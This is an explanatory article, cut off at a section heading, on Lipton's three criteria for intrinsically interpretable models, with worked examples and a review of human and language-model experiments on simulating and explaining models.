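# Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency: three criteria for intrinsically interpretable models

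## What are the three criteria, and why were they proposed?

An intrinsically interpretable model is a machine-learning model that a person should be able to understand from its own structure, without a separate explanation. Small decision trees and short linear formulas are the usual examples. Researchers commonly define the term by three criteria: simulatability (a person can work through the whole model), decomposability (each part has a meaning of its own) and algorithmic transparency (the learning procedure has known properties). Zachary Lipton set them out in a 2016 workshop paper, and surveys of the field have repeated them since, often with changes.

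The three criteria apply to models produced by supervised learning. A learning algorithm takes a large collection of examples, each an input paired with its correct output, and produces a model, which is a function that returns an output for new inputs. The inputs are usually lists of features, such as a loan applicant's income and number of late payments. The practitioner first picks a model family, meaning all models of one form, and the algorithm then searches that family for a model that fits the examples well.

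A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no decision, it compares the sum with a threshold. A decision tree is a branching sequence of questions, usually about one feature at a time. A prediction starts at the root, follows the answers through the inner nodes and ends at a leaf, which holds the output. A neural network consists of units called artificial neurons, each of which forms a weighted sum of its inputs and passes that sum through a fixed function. In a deep network, the neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Christoph Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, that one prediction from such a network can take millions of multiplications, more than any person could follow.

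People who want to know why a large network gave a certain output therefore turn to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. A saliency map, for instance, marks the pixels of an image that would most change the network's output if they changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard argument for using intrinsically interpretable models instead. Post-hoc methods only approximate the model, so they may misrepresent how it reached a decision, whereas an intrinsically interpretable model comes with an exact representation of its own logic. This is correct, since a printed decision tree is the model itself, but an exact representation isn't necessarily one that a reader can understand.

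The distinction between the two approaches is also less sharp than the argument implies. An analyst can explain a linear model's prediction by multiplying each feature by its weight and then subtracting that feature's average effect in the data. Molnar points out that the results are Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features and normally count as a post-hoc explanation. In an abstract for a 2023 workshop, Sokol and Vogt call the distinction vague and add that built-in interpretability still has no widely accepted definition.

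### Lipton's complaint

Lipton started from this lack of a definition. Practitioners commonly held that linear models were interpretable and that neural networks were black boxes. Lipton questioned this in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a 2015 post on the data-science site KDnuggets, using the example of a linear classifier that diagnoses diabetes. If the classifier has a handful of features, a sentence naming the largest contributions might give a fair picture of a prediction, but if it has a million, with the evidence scattered across all of them, the same sentence could badly misdescribe the model. The weights can also be misleading. One would expect sugar intake to get a positive weight, but if the data also contain blood glucose, a much better predictor, training shifts the weight to blood glucose.

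A year later, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) broadened this doubt into a general criticism that researchers repeatedly called models interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". The literature he reviewed suggested the second.

Lipton first asked why anyone wanted interpretability at all. The usual scores for a supervised model are calculated from only its predictions and the correct answers. People who still want an interpretation once they have these scores must care about something the scores leave out. In Lipton's example, an employer wants to hire productive staff but also wants the hiring procedure to be ethical and lawful, and nobody knows how to write ethics into the quantity that training optimises. He found five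 such aims in the literature.

Trust comes first, and Lipton thought it the least clear. If trust just means confidence that a model performs well, then a sufficiently accurate model can be trusted and interpretability adds nothing. Trust might instead be a feeling of ease with a model one understands, or a willingness to hand over control. That willingness depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as on how many. People lose little by relying on a model that fails only where they also fail, but a model that fails on cases they find easy still needs a supervisor.

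Others hoped to learn about causes. A simple regression may show a strong association between thalidomide and birth defects, which a researcher can then test by experiment. The association alone does not prove that thalidomide causes birth defects, since some unobserved factor may cause both.

Another aim was transfer to new conditions. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), whose model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. This was accurate in the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept their risk low. Lipton's second case, credit scoring, is a difficulty for advocates of simple models. The scoring company FICO gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a linear model that uses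 a fixed curve to convert a sum into a probability. Applicants can still raise their scores, for instance by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount.

The remaining aims were information and fairness. A diagnostic system might inform a doctor by showing similar past patients, even if this reveals nothing about how the system works. Fairness requires more, because someone detained by a court over a predicted risk of reoffending needs reasons specific enough to be proved wrong, and a way to contest them. A method can therefore serve one of the five aims very well and be useless for another, so calling a model interpretable doesn't specify which aims it serves.

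### Three levels of transparency

Having separated the aims, Lipton turned to the properties that might make a model interpretable. He divided these into post-hoc explanation and transparency, by which he meant some understanding of the mechanism by which the model works. Transparency he considered at three levels:

- Simulatability concerns the whole model: a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
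- Decomposability concerns the parts: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure: it has known properties, such as a proof that training converges to a unique solution.

Lipton introduced these as separate "notions" of transparency, and his discussion shows that they can conflict. Linear models have algorithmic transparency, but a person can't simulate one that has too many features. Linear models also often need heavily engineered features to match a deep network's accuracy, and then nobody can say what the weights mean. The deep network works on raw or lightly processed inputs that a person at least recognises, but it lacks the linear model's algorithmic transparency. A practitioner who chooses between the two must often give up some decomposability or some algorithmic transparency. The revised version of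 *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2018, keeps the same three notions.

Lipton advised anyone who claims that a model is interpretable to fix a specific definition, so that they can then show directly that the model meets it. Because even a decision tree or a linear formula can grow too large for a person to hold in mind, he concluded that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable". Oddly, his three criteria became the standard grounds for calling those same families intrinsically interpretable.

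### From notions to checklist

Much of the change is visible in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), an influential survey of some 400 works. It arranges Lipton's levels as nested classes, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. A table then compares model families on the three levels. Linear models, decision trees and four other families have an entry for each level. Tree ensembles (which combine the predictions of many trees), support vector machines (classifiers that place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from both) and neural networks have a cross for all three.

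The survey's entries give the conditions under which a model meets each criterion. A decision tree is simulatable while it is small, only decomposable once it is too large to work through, and only algorithmically transparent when it is larger still and its features are complex. This is consistent with Lipton's point about size, but it treats three different questions as stages of one decline, which his definitions don't support. For example, a formula that adds two numbers from columns headed only "V17" and "V42" is simulatable, because anyone can do the sum in seconds, but not decomposable, because nobody can say what its inputs stand for. Meeting one criterion guarantees meeting the next only if the definitions are written that way, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do change at least one of them. They treat algorithmic transparency chiefly as the user's ability to follow how a model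 gets from input to output, which is different from understanding how the model was learned.

Later works copied the list but used it in different ways. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, shortened the table and replaced its crosses with "not applicable". *Explainable AI* (2021) describes transparent models as satisfying all three properties, but its examples include the support vector machine, which fails all three in the 2019 table. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) lists simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency in that order and describes each level as including the one before it. Taken literally, this reverses the nesting, because every algorithmically transparent model would have to be simulatable.

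Papers from 2026 apply the criteria no more uniformly than earlier ones. Billa and colleagues, who compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, assign each method one primary label. They label decision trees "simulatable" and linear regression "decomposable", and reserve "algorithmically transparent" for naive Bayes (a simple probability model) and nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the most similar known examples. Lipton, however, used linear models to illustrate algorithmic transparency. Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees*, cite Lipton for their criteria but require only simulatability and decomposability. They also come closer than most to what he asked for, because they specify who must simulate the model, namely a biologist following it step by step for a single example.

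The wider vocabulary is also unsettled. In *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026) tabulate definitions of interpretability and related terms from thirteen works. One work equates interpretability with explainability, another holds that no all-purpose definition is possible, and a third makes interpretability relative to the particular person trying to understand.

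### One rule in three forms

A small example gives us reason to doubt that a model's family tells us what we need to know, which is the assumption behind a checklist organized by model family. Suppose a lender refuses a loan only if the applicant missed a payment and has no guarantor (someone who promises to pay if the applicant doesn't). We'll call this the loan rule.

As a decision tree, the rule starts with the question "Missed a payment?" A no leads to approval, and a yes leads to a second question, "Guarantor?", where yes leads to approval and no to refusal. The tree has two questions and three leaves.

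The same rule can take the form of a linear score. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and compute

score = 1 − missed + guarantor,

with approval at 1 or more. Everyone starts with one point, a missed payment costs a point, and a guarantor adds one.

The rule can also be written as a minimal neural network. A single artificial neuron receives the two inputs, gives "missed" the weight −1 and "guarantor" the weight +1, adds a constant of 1, and outputs 1 (approve) if the sum is at least 1 and 0 (refuse) otherwise. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) likewise present linear regression as a neural network in a section of their textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning*, and the online edition's chapter *Linear Regression* calls the model "a single artificial neuron". The loan rule's neuron differs only in adding a threshold.

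With two yes-or-no inputs there are four kinds of applicant, so one can check every case.

| Missed a payment | Guarantor | Path through the tree | Score | Neuron's output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no → approve | 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 | approve |
| no | yes | no → approve | 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 | 1 | approve |
| yes | no | yes, no → refuse | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 0 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes, yes → approve | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 | 1 | approve |

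The tree, the score and the neuron give the same decision for every applicant, so this one function belongs to three model families at once. Not every function does. If a lender refused applicants when exactly one of the two facts held, a tree could represent the rule, but no weighted sum with a single threshold could. The three forms also follow different steps. For an applicant with no missed payment, the tree stops after one question and never checks for a guarantor, while the score and the neuron always use both facts.

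If the checklist is applied by model family, the loan rule passes as a tree and as a score but looks doubtful as a network. The surveys address this case in their text, though not in their tables. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count a single perceptron, which is a neuron of this kind, as simulatable, and Belle and Papantonis allow that a network with no hidden layers (no neurons between the inputs and the output) could qualify. This exception is needed because adding up the score takes the same arithmetic as computing the neuron's output.

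## What does it take for a person to simulate a model, and how is that tested?

Simulatability is about whether a person can work through a model, as anyone can do in a few seconds with the loan rule's single neuron. Lipton gave two versions of this criterion. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. The more practical version requires that a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time.

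A model can satisfy one of these two versions but not the other, because someone with pencil and paper can finish a long calculation without having the whole of it in mind. Later definitions tend to emphasize one or the other. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues want a model to be self-contained enough for a person to reason about it as a whole. Billa and colleagues also want the reader to inspect the entire model at once, but they say the limit is the mental effort of tracing a decision path.

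### Whole model or single path

Lipton noted that the number of nodes in a decision tree may grow much faster than the length of the path from root to leaf. He therefore suggested that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for one prediction.

A few counts show how large the gap can be. Take a full binary tree of depth 10, in which every path contains ten yes-or-no questions. The number of questions doubles at each level, so the tree has

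1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023

questions, and one more doubling gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. A prediction needs only 10 comparisons, since the reader answers one question per level and can ignore the other 1,013. An eleventh level would double the size of the printed tree and add a single comparison.

A linear model uses all its non-zero weights in every prediction. With 1,000 of them, each prediction takes 1,000 multiplications, plus 1,000 additions to sum the products and the constant. Features with a weight of zero drop out of the sum, so Lipton linked his definition of simulatability to the common claim that sparse linear models are easier to interpret than dense ones.

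A neural network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters. Each hidden unit has two weights and a constant, which makes nine, and the output unit has three weights and a constant, which makes four.

| Model | Total size | Work for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree of depth 10 | 1,023 questions, 1,024 leaves | 10 comparisons |
| Linear model with 1,000 non-zero weights | 1,000 weights and a constant | 1,000 multiplications, 1,000 additions |
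| Network with 2 inputs, 3 hidden units, 1 output | 13 parameters | 9 multiplications, 9 additions, and a fixed function for each of the 4 units |

The network is smaller than the linear model and takes less work per prediction. It is also far smaller than the tree, though a single prediction from the tree takes less work. Lipton therefore concludes that simulatability depends on a model's size, whatever its family, and that even a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list.

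For trees, the size that matters depends on what the reader wants to know. An applicant who wants to check her own refusal needs to follow only one path. A regulator who wants to know whether the lender ever refuses people with a clean payment record has to check every path that ends in a refusal, and a tree with 1,024 leaves could have hundreds of them.

The phrase "reasonable time" is a bigger problem. Lipton conceded that it is subjective but argued that human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. Yet three orders of magnitude are the difference between one minute and nearly seventeen hours. If a person with a calculator needs ten seconds for each multiplication, the nine multiplications in the small network take a minute and a half, and the thousand in the linear model take almost three hours. A bank clerk with a queue of customers would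 call three hours unreasonable, while an expert witness preparing for a trial might not.

So the definition clearly excludes a model with a billion weights, since one prediction would take about three centuries at the same pace. But it doesn't settle the cases people are likely to disagree about unless we also specify who the reader is, how long they have and what tools they may use. An experiment has to specify all of these anyway, which is one reason to prefer experiments to argument here.

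### What the proxies miss

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually report a numerical proxy calculated from the model. Common proxies are the depth of a tree, its number of leaves, the number of non-zero weights and the number of operations needed to make a prediction.

A tree's depth is the most questions a person must answer for one prediction, but trees of the same depth can differ greatly in size. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,023 questions, or only 10 if one answer to every question leads straight to a leaf. Depth also doesn't reflect how many cases follow the longest path, so some researchers use the mean path length instead. Even this may not track effort closely. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), graduate students and postdocs in machine learning took an average of 31.62 seconds to simulate a decision tree with a medium mean path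 length and 30.94 seconds for one with a high mean path length. The medians rose as expected, from 26.86 to 30.32 seconds, but with only seven or nine people per tree, neither comparison is strong evidence.

The number of leaves has the opposite weakness. It measures the size of the whole tree but not the length of its paths. A tree with 1,024 leaves can have a depth of only 10, or as much as 1,023 if it is lopsided.

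The number of non-zero weights in a linear model does seem to affect how well people can simulate it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw functionally identical models that differed in the number of features and in whether the internals were visible. Participants who saw a model with few features and visible internals simulated it best, although visible internals made them worse at catching its large mistakes. The count doesn't reflect how hard the weights are to calculate with. The loan rule's weights are 1 and −1, so the reader only has to count points. If the weights were 0.37 and −2.418, the count would be the same, but most readers would need a calculator.

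An operation count applies to every model family and so allows comparisons between them, but it treats all operations as equally hard. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, found that they are far from equal. They generated 1,000 random formulas and put multiple-choice questions about them to 334 people, mostly through university mailing lists and social media. Half of the questions were about simulation, such as which of four numbers is closest to the formula's output. The other half were about how the formula behaves as one variable changes. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence to get a percentage score, and then fitted a linear model to it:

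score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings of one non-arithmetic operation directly in another

Size counts every variable, constant and operation. Adding "+ 2" to a formula adds two to its size and one to its operation count, which lowers the estimated score by 0.9 points. Taking the sine of part of the formula lowers it by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the sine directly encloses another non-arithmetic operation, such as a cosine. A plain operation count would treat the addition and the nested sine the same, though by this estimate the sine lowers the score more than nine times as much. The estimate is rough because it is based on 73 groups of answers, explains about half of the variation in held-out data, and mixes simulation with the other kind of question.

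The layout of a model can also matter. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), students used rule models from five learning methods to predict credit-card cases. They did worst with the only method that joins its rules by "else if", where a rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. The paper gives this ordering as the likely reason, which is plausible, but the models also differed in many other ways.

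### Slack's experiment on three model families

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested whether one proxy, the operation count, tracks what people can do, and also compared three model families. They recruited 1,000 people with at least a high-school education through the survey platform Prolific and paid them $3.50 each. Every participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order.

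For each model, the participant first worked out the yes-or-no output for a given input, a task called forward simulation. The researchers then changed one number in the input slightly and asked for the new output.

Participants saw the tree as an ordinary diagram. For the logistic regression, they used a worksheet to multiply each input by its weight, add up the products and a constant, and type the total into a formula that a search engine could evaluate. A result of 0.5 or more meant yes. For the network, they filled in the same worksheet for each unit, with one page per layer. In the second task, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks to fill in, which encouraged them to judge the effect of the change without redoing the sums.

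Slack and colleagues chose the inputs so that half of the correct answers were yes and the small change altered the output half the time. Guessing would therefore score 50% on both tasks, as would repeating one's previous answer. They analysed responses from the 930 participants who solved a simple addition problem and confirmed at the end that they had really tried.

| Model | Correct simulations | Correct after a small change | Correct on both |
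|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Small neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People simulated all three models better than chance. After the small change, they still did so for the other two models, but their answers for the network could not be distinguished from guessing. Decision trees did better than the other two models on every measure.

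Because the answer was yes or no, correct guesses inflate these percentages. If everyone who failed to work out the output guessed, 60% correct means only about 20% of participants worked it out. The same correction gives about 27% for logistic regression and 54% for trees. This correction is crude, since some people make slips instead of guessing, but it suggests that many of these adults failed to follow even a tree.

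### Why regression didn't clearly beat the network

Slack and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between how well people simulated logistic regression (592 correct answers) and the network (556), although the usual ranking of model families implies a clear gap. They suggest that the two worksheets were too similar. This fits Lipton's view, because once a worksheet breaks both models into multiplications and additions, simulating the network is mainly a longer version of the same exercise.

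A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally easy to simulate. Slack and colleagues multiplied every p-value by 28, the number of tests they had considered, to guard against chance findings. For this comparison the product was 1.3, which is too large to be a probability and means only that the difference was not significant after the correction. Dividing by 28 gives the uncorrected p-value, about 0.046, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiment therefore leaves open whether people simulate the two models equally well.

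Logistic regression beat the network significantly on the changed inputs, with 579 correct answers against 499. A person can see fairly easily what a small change does to a weighted sum, because the total moves by the change times the weight. In the network, the same change passes through several units, and each hidden unit outputs zero whenever its total is negative, so a change may have no effect until some total crosses zero.

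It is also unclear how large the network was. The paper describes one hidden layer of three units, which with two inputs would be the 13-parameter network counted above. However, its picture of the worksheet shows two hidden layers of three units, which would make 25 parameters and require considerably more arithmetic.

### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues counted operations by running each model in a simple program that logged every arithmetic and logical step. For a tree, each question takes three operations: one to look up the value, one to check whether the node is a leaf, and one to choose a branch. In their example, an input that reached a leaf after five questions took 17 operations and one that reached a leaf after ten took 32, which is three per question plus two at the leaf. By this formula, the loan rule's tree takes 5 operations for an applicant with no missed payment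 and 8 for everyone else. The count measures the work for one prediction, which is Lipton's second subtype, and doesn't include the rest of the tree.

Slack and colleagues preregistered predictions that more operations would increase the time people took and lower their accuracy. The prediction about time held across all the tasks, and some people spent more than 30 minutes on a single network. Although participants simulated neural networks with above-chance accuracy, the researchers conclude that these networks are not simulatable when time is short. They suspect that people kept going only because they feared losing their pay. Experiments that reward persistence tend to overestimate how much time is reasonable for simulating a model.

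For trees, accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose, but there was no clear trend within either logistic regressions or networks. Every network took more operations than every regression, so the data can't separate the effect of operation count from that of model type. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and the researchers tentatively suggest that people struggle beyond 100 operations. No tree or regression in the experiment required that many, so the limit could apply only to networks.

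Slack and colleagues used synthetic data for all of the models and labelled the inputs only "a", "b", "c" and so on, so that nobody could use prior knowledge of loans or medicine in place of the model. The results are therefore little guide to how a loan officer would do with a loan model, since someone who knows the field might read the model faster or skip steps. The models were also very small. The largest had five inputs, because the researchers dropped a planned dataset with ten when pilot participants took too long. They regard both tasks as a lower bound, meaning that a model people can't simulate shouldn't count as interpretable, but success on the tasks doesn't prove that a model is interpretable.

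### What slows readers of a rule set

Slack and colleagues compared whole families of models, and model size varied only with the dataset. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) instead used only rule sets and changed their properties one at a time. A rule set is a list of if-then lines in which the reader looks for the line that applies. The loan rule would be a single line, "missed a payment and no guarantor → refuse", with approval for everyone else.

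To keep prior knowledge out, the researchers wrote rule sets about aliens. In one version the rules gave an alien's food preferences, and in the other they gave its medical treatment. Participants either predicted a suitable recommendation from the rules (simulation), checked a given recommendation (verification), or said whether a recommendation's correctness would change if one observation changed (a counterfactual question). The experiments varied three things:

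- Size: 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's output.
- New concepts: 1, 3 or 5 of them, which the rules either defined by name or spelled out in full wherever they were needed.
- Repetition: each input condition appeared in the rules 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

A new concept in the loan rule might be the line "uncovered = missed a payment and no guarantor", followed by "uncovered → refuse".

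Of the features tested, new concepts slowed people down most, and a count of lines or rules misses them. Each new concept added about six seconds in both versions, so going from one to five added roughly 24 seconds. Each extra line added about one second, or eight or nine seconds for going from 2 lines to 10, but this effect was statistically significant in only one version. Repetition added a second or two at most, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no effect.

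Participants were faster when the rules spelled a concept out than when the rules referred to it by name, by 13 seconds in the medical version and 8 in the food version. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help, just as nine letters are easier to remember when grouped into three familiar abbreviations. A likely reason for the result is that a named concept makes the reader find two lines, the definition and the rule that uses it. The names were also new to the participants, and familiar terms might have worked differently.

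None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, but this does not show that complexity only slows people down. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of 900 recruits. The findings therefore apply to people who could already do the task and who took as long as they needed. Lage and colleagues expect that under a time limit, participants would make errors where they had previously been slow.

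Simulation was the fastest of the three tasks. When the researchers varied size, counterfactual questions took 21 seconds longer than simulation in the medical version and 14 seconds longer in the food version, and participants got them wrong more often. Slack's participants answered faster after the small change than before it. The two results are compatible because Slack's participants had just simulated the same model on almost the same input and still had their calculations in front of them. Lage's participants got a new case with each question and probably had to simulate it before they could consider the change.

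*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier experiment by the same group, which is the closest thing to a replication. It used only the verification task, and 452 of its 600 recruits entered the analysis. New concepts and extra lines also slowed people down, and people were again faster when concepts were spelled out than when they were named. The sizes of the effects were less stable. An extra line added more than three seconds in 2018 but about one in 2019, and repetition significantly affected time in the earlier food version but not in the later one. Accuracy fell slightly with length in 2018, clearly so only in the medical version, and this didn't recur in 2019. New concepts therefore look like a real burden, but the timings vary too much to use as constants when designing a model.

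### Prediction without calculation

Participants in all of these experiments could see the model, but Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) kept it hidden in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They assigned each of 1,250 people to one of 25 algorithms that rank political posts in a social-media feed. Each participant saw a feed in ranked order, with no information about how the algorithm worked, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

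People predicted some very complex algorithms well, including ones built on large language models, but did little better than chance on some very simple ones, such as counts of certain terms. Popowski and colleagues had proposed in advance that success depends on three conditions: people recognise the concept behind the ranking, it is a single coherent concept, and the algorithm applies it as they would. Accuracy was highest when an algorithm met all three conditions and close to chance when it failed even one. A language model that ranks posts by how political they are can be easy to predict because people know what "political" means and mostly agree on it.

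The participants applied a concept of their own that happened to give the same answers as the algorithm, rather than stepping through a calculation as Lipton described. Their success is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that size decides whether a person can simulate a model. Their approach may be enough for someone who only wants to anticipate a feed. It is less suitable for someone who needs to check a particular decision, because they could not tell from their own reasoning when their concept and the algorithm disagreed.

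The finding may also explain why new concepts made the tasks in Lage's experiments so much harder. Readers had to learn invented words defined elsewhere on the page, whereas Popowski's easiest algorithms relied on concepts people already knew.

### Explanations and artificial readers

Many researchers now use "simulatability" for a property of explanations. In this newer sense, an explanation has high simulatability if it helps someone predict a model's outputs on new inputs. The model can be any size, because the reader works from the explanation and never runs the model's calculations. The usual test compares predictions made with the explanation to those made without it.

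*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) applied this test to explanations that language models give of their own answers. A language model answered yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explained each answer. Participants then predicted how the model would answer a variant of the question, first without the explanation and then with it. The variants came from seven methods. Some used a language model to write them, and others made controlled changes, such as turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?"

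When 28 volunteers saw explanations from GPT-4 (2023), their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Participants' written comments indicate that explanations helped mostly when they stated a criterion that people could apply directly to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive but irrelevant detail led someone to abandon a correct prediction.

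Hong and Roth also used language models in place of human participants, as many researchers now do to save money. The explanations appeared far more useful to the models than to people, raising a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. But on the questions that people had also answered, model and human predictions agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This suggests that gains measured with language models are a poor guide to how much explanations help people.

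Another difficulty is that the artificial reader may not need the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied language models that predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that reads a short biography and names the person's profession. The simulating model received a description of the task and one of three kinds of explanation: concepts extracted from inside the classifier, markings of the words that influenced a prediction, or written justifications. In most conditions it also received examples of the classifier's predictions. It then predicted the classifier's output on new texts.

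The classifier had labelled half of the test texts correctly and half incorrectly, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would match it on half of them and score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators that received only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7. The correctly classified texts can contribute at most 0.5 to this score, so at least 0.2 must come from the classifier's mistakes. The simulators therefore reproduced at least 40% of those mistakes without any information about the classifier, apparently because the same texts are difficult for both systems.

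Explanations added little to this. The gains were statistically significant but small for three of the four simulating models, and the fourth showed the reverse pattern. The content of the explanation often seemed to make no difference. One method characterised the class "dentist" mainly by academic words that count against it, and another by words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", yet both got the same average score, 0.712, on that group of professions. Poché and colleagues propose that the simulators solve the classification task themselves and make little use of the explanation. Explanations helped most clearly in a task with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly is hard. They add that these results don't prove that the simulators ignore explanations altogether.

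A language model that has never seen the loan rule could guess many of its decisions from general knowledge of lending, because lenders tend to refuse people who miss payments. But the rule approves an applicant who has no income and has never missed a payment, and the model would get that case wrong. Only cases like this, where the rule and general knowledge lead to different decisions, can show whether the simulator has read the rule.

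One remedy is to hide the class names, so that the simulator sees only "Class 0" and "Class 1" and has to learn what they stand for from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a new loophole. They built a deliberately empty explanation that only names the predicted class, so that texts in Class 0 come with the concept "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier works, but it reveals what the label means, and the simulator can then solve the task as before. This empty explanation beat every genuine concept-based method in the test.

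Poché and colleagues therefore recommend using an empty explanation of this kind as a baseline, testing several simulators, including more cases that the classifier gets wrong, and choosing tasks that the simulator can't already solve. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not hold for larger models. A larger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also be better at solving the task without one.

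## When does each part of a model have a meaning of its own?

The participants in Slack's experiment could work out predictions without knowing what their inputs stood for. Decomposability requires this missing knowledge, and it applies to each of the three kinds of part that Lipton named:

- An input, such as a patient's blood pressure, should be something the reader recognises.
- A parameter is a number that training sets. Lipton suggested that a linear model's weight could stand for the strength of association between a feature and the output.
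- A calculation is a step on the way to the prediction. One question in a decision tree, for example, might pick out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150.

Lipton linked this criterion to the older idea of intelligibility. In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) wanted users to be able to understand what each feature contributes to a prediction. This is a narrower demand than Lipton's, because it doesn't require the inputs to be recognisable or every parameter to have a meaning.

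### Reading weights and curves

Take an invented linear model that gives loan applicants a score:

score = 20 + 0.5 × income in thousands − 8 × late payments

An applicant with an income of 40,000 and two late payments gets 20 + 20 − 16 = 24 points. Each number has a plain meaning. Everyone starts with 20 points, each extra thousand of income adds half a point, and each late payment subtracts eight. But using the model also means treating every extra thousand alike, which is rarely plausible. A rise from 10,000 to 11,000 counts for as much as one from 200,000 to 201,000.

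A generalized additive model removes this restriction by replacing each weight with a curve:

g(y) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here y is the prediction, each x is a feature, and each f is a curve, which Lou and colleagues call a shape function, for one feature. The link function g converts the prediction to a scale on which the contributions add up. If the prediction is an ordinary quantity such as a price, g usually leaves it unchanged.

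The height of a curve above a feature's value on the horizontal axis is that feature's contribution to the sum. Suppose the lender's income curve has a height of −10 at 10,000, +5 at 40,000 and +6 at 100,000. Raising income from 10,000 to 40,000 then adds 15 points, and raising it further to 100,000 adds only one more. This holds for every applicant because the curve depends only on income. Only differences in height are meaningful, since one could raise a whole curve by five points and lower another by five without changing any prediction.

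Lou and colleagues fitted such a model to data on 1,030 concrete samples, with eight features describing their ingredients and age. Cement's contribution to the concrete's strength rose almost in a straight line with the amount used, but the contributions of water and age followed complicated curves. A linear model has to give age a single slope, and the researchers warn that reading that slope as age's contribution would be misleading.

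They rank linear models highest for intelligibility, additive models next, and models with unrestricted interactions lowest. This ranking is their own judgement, since their experiments measured prediction error, not intelligibility. Average error, scaled so that a traditional additive model scores 1.00, was 1.45 for linear models, 0.95 for the best new additive method, and 0.84 for random forests (large collections of trees). So one curve per feature could recover most of the accuracy that linear models lacked compared with random forests on these datasets.

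Lipton's definition of decomposability doesn't say how to divide a model into parts, yet whether a model meets the definition can depend on that division. The most accurate additive method, for example, builds each curve by adding up many small trees, and nobody could give an intuitive explanation of every threshold in every tree. Taken literally, the definition therefore excludes the model, although its curves are easy to read. The sensible response is to count each whole curve as one part.

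For yes-or-no predictions, the link function is usually the logarithm of the odds, so the contributions don't add up as probabilities. A feature that contributes one unit raises the predicted probability of repayment from 50% to 73% for an applicant whose sum was 0, but only from 95% to 98% for an applicant whose sum was 3. One unit therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points.

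### What interaction terms do

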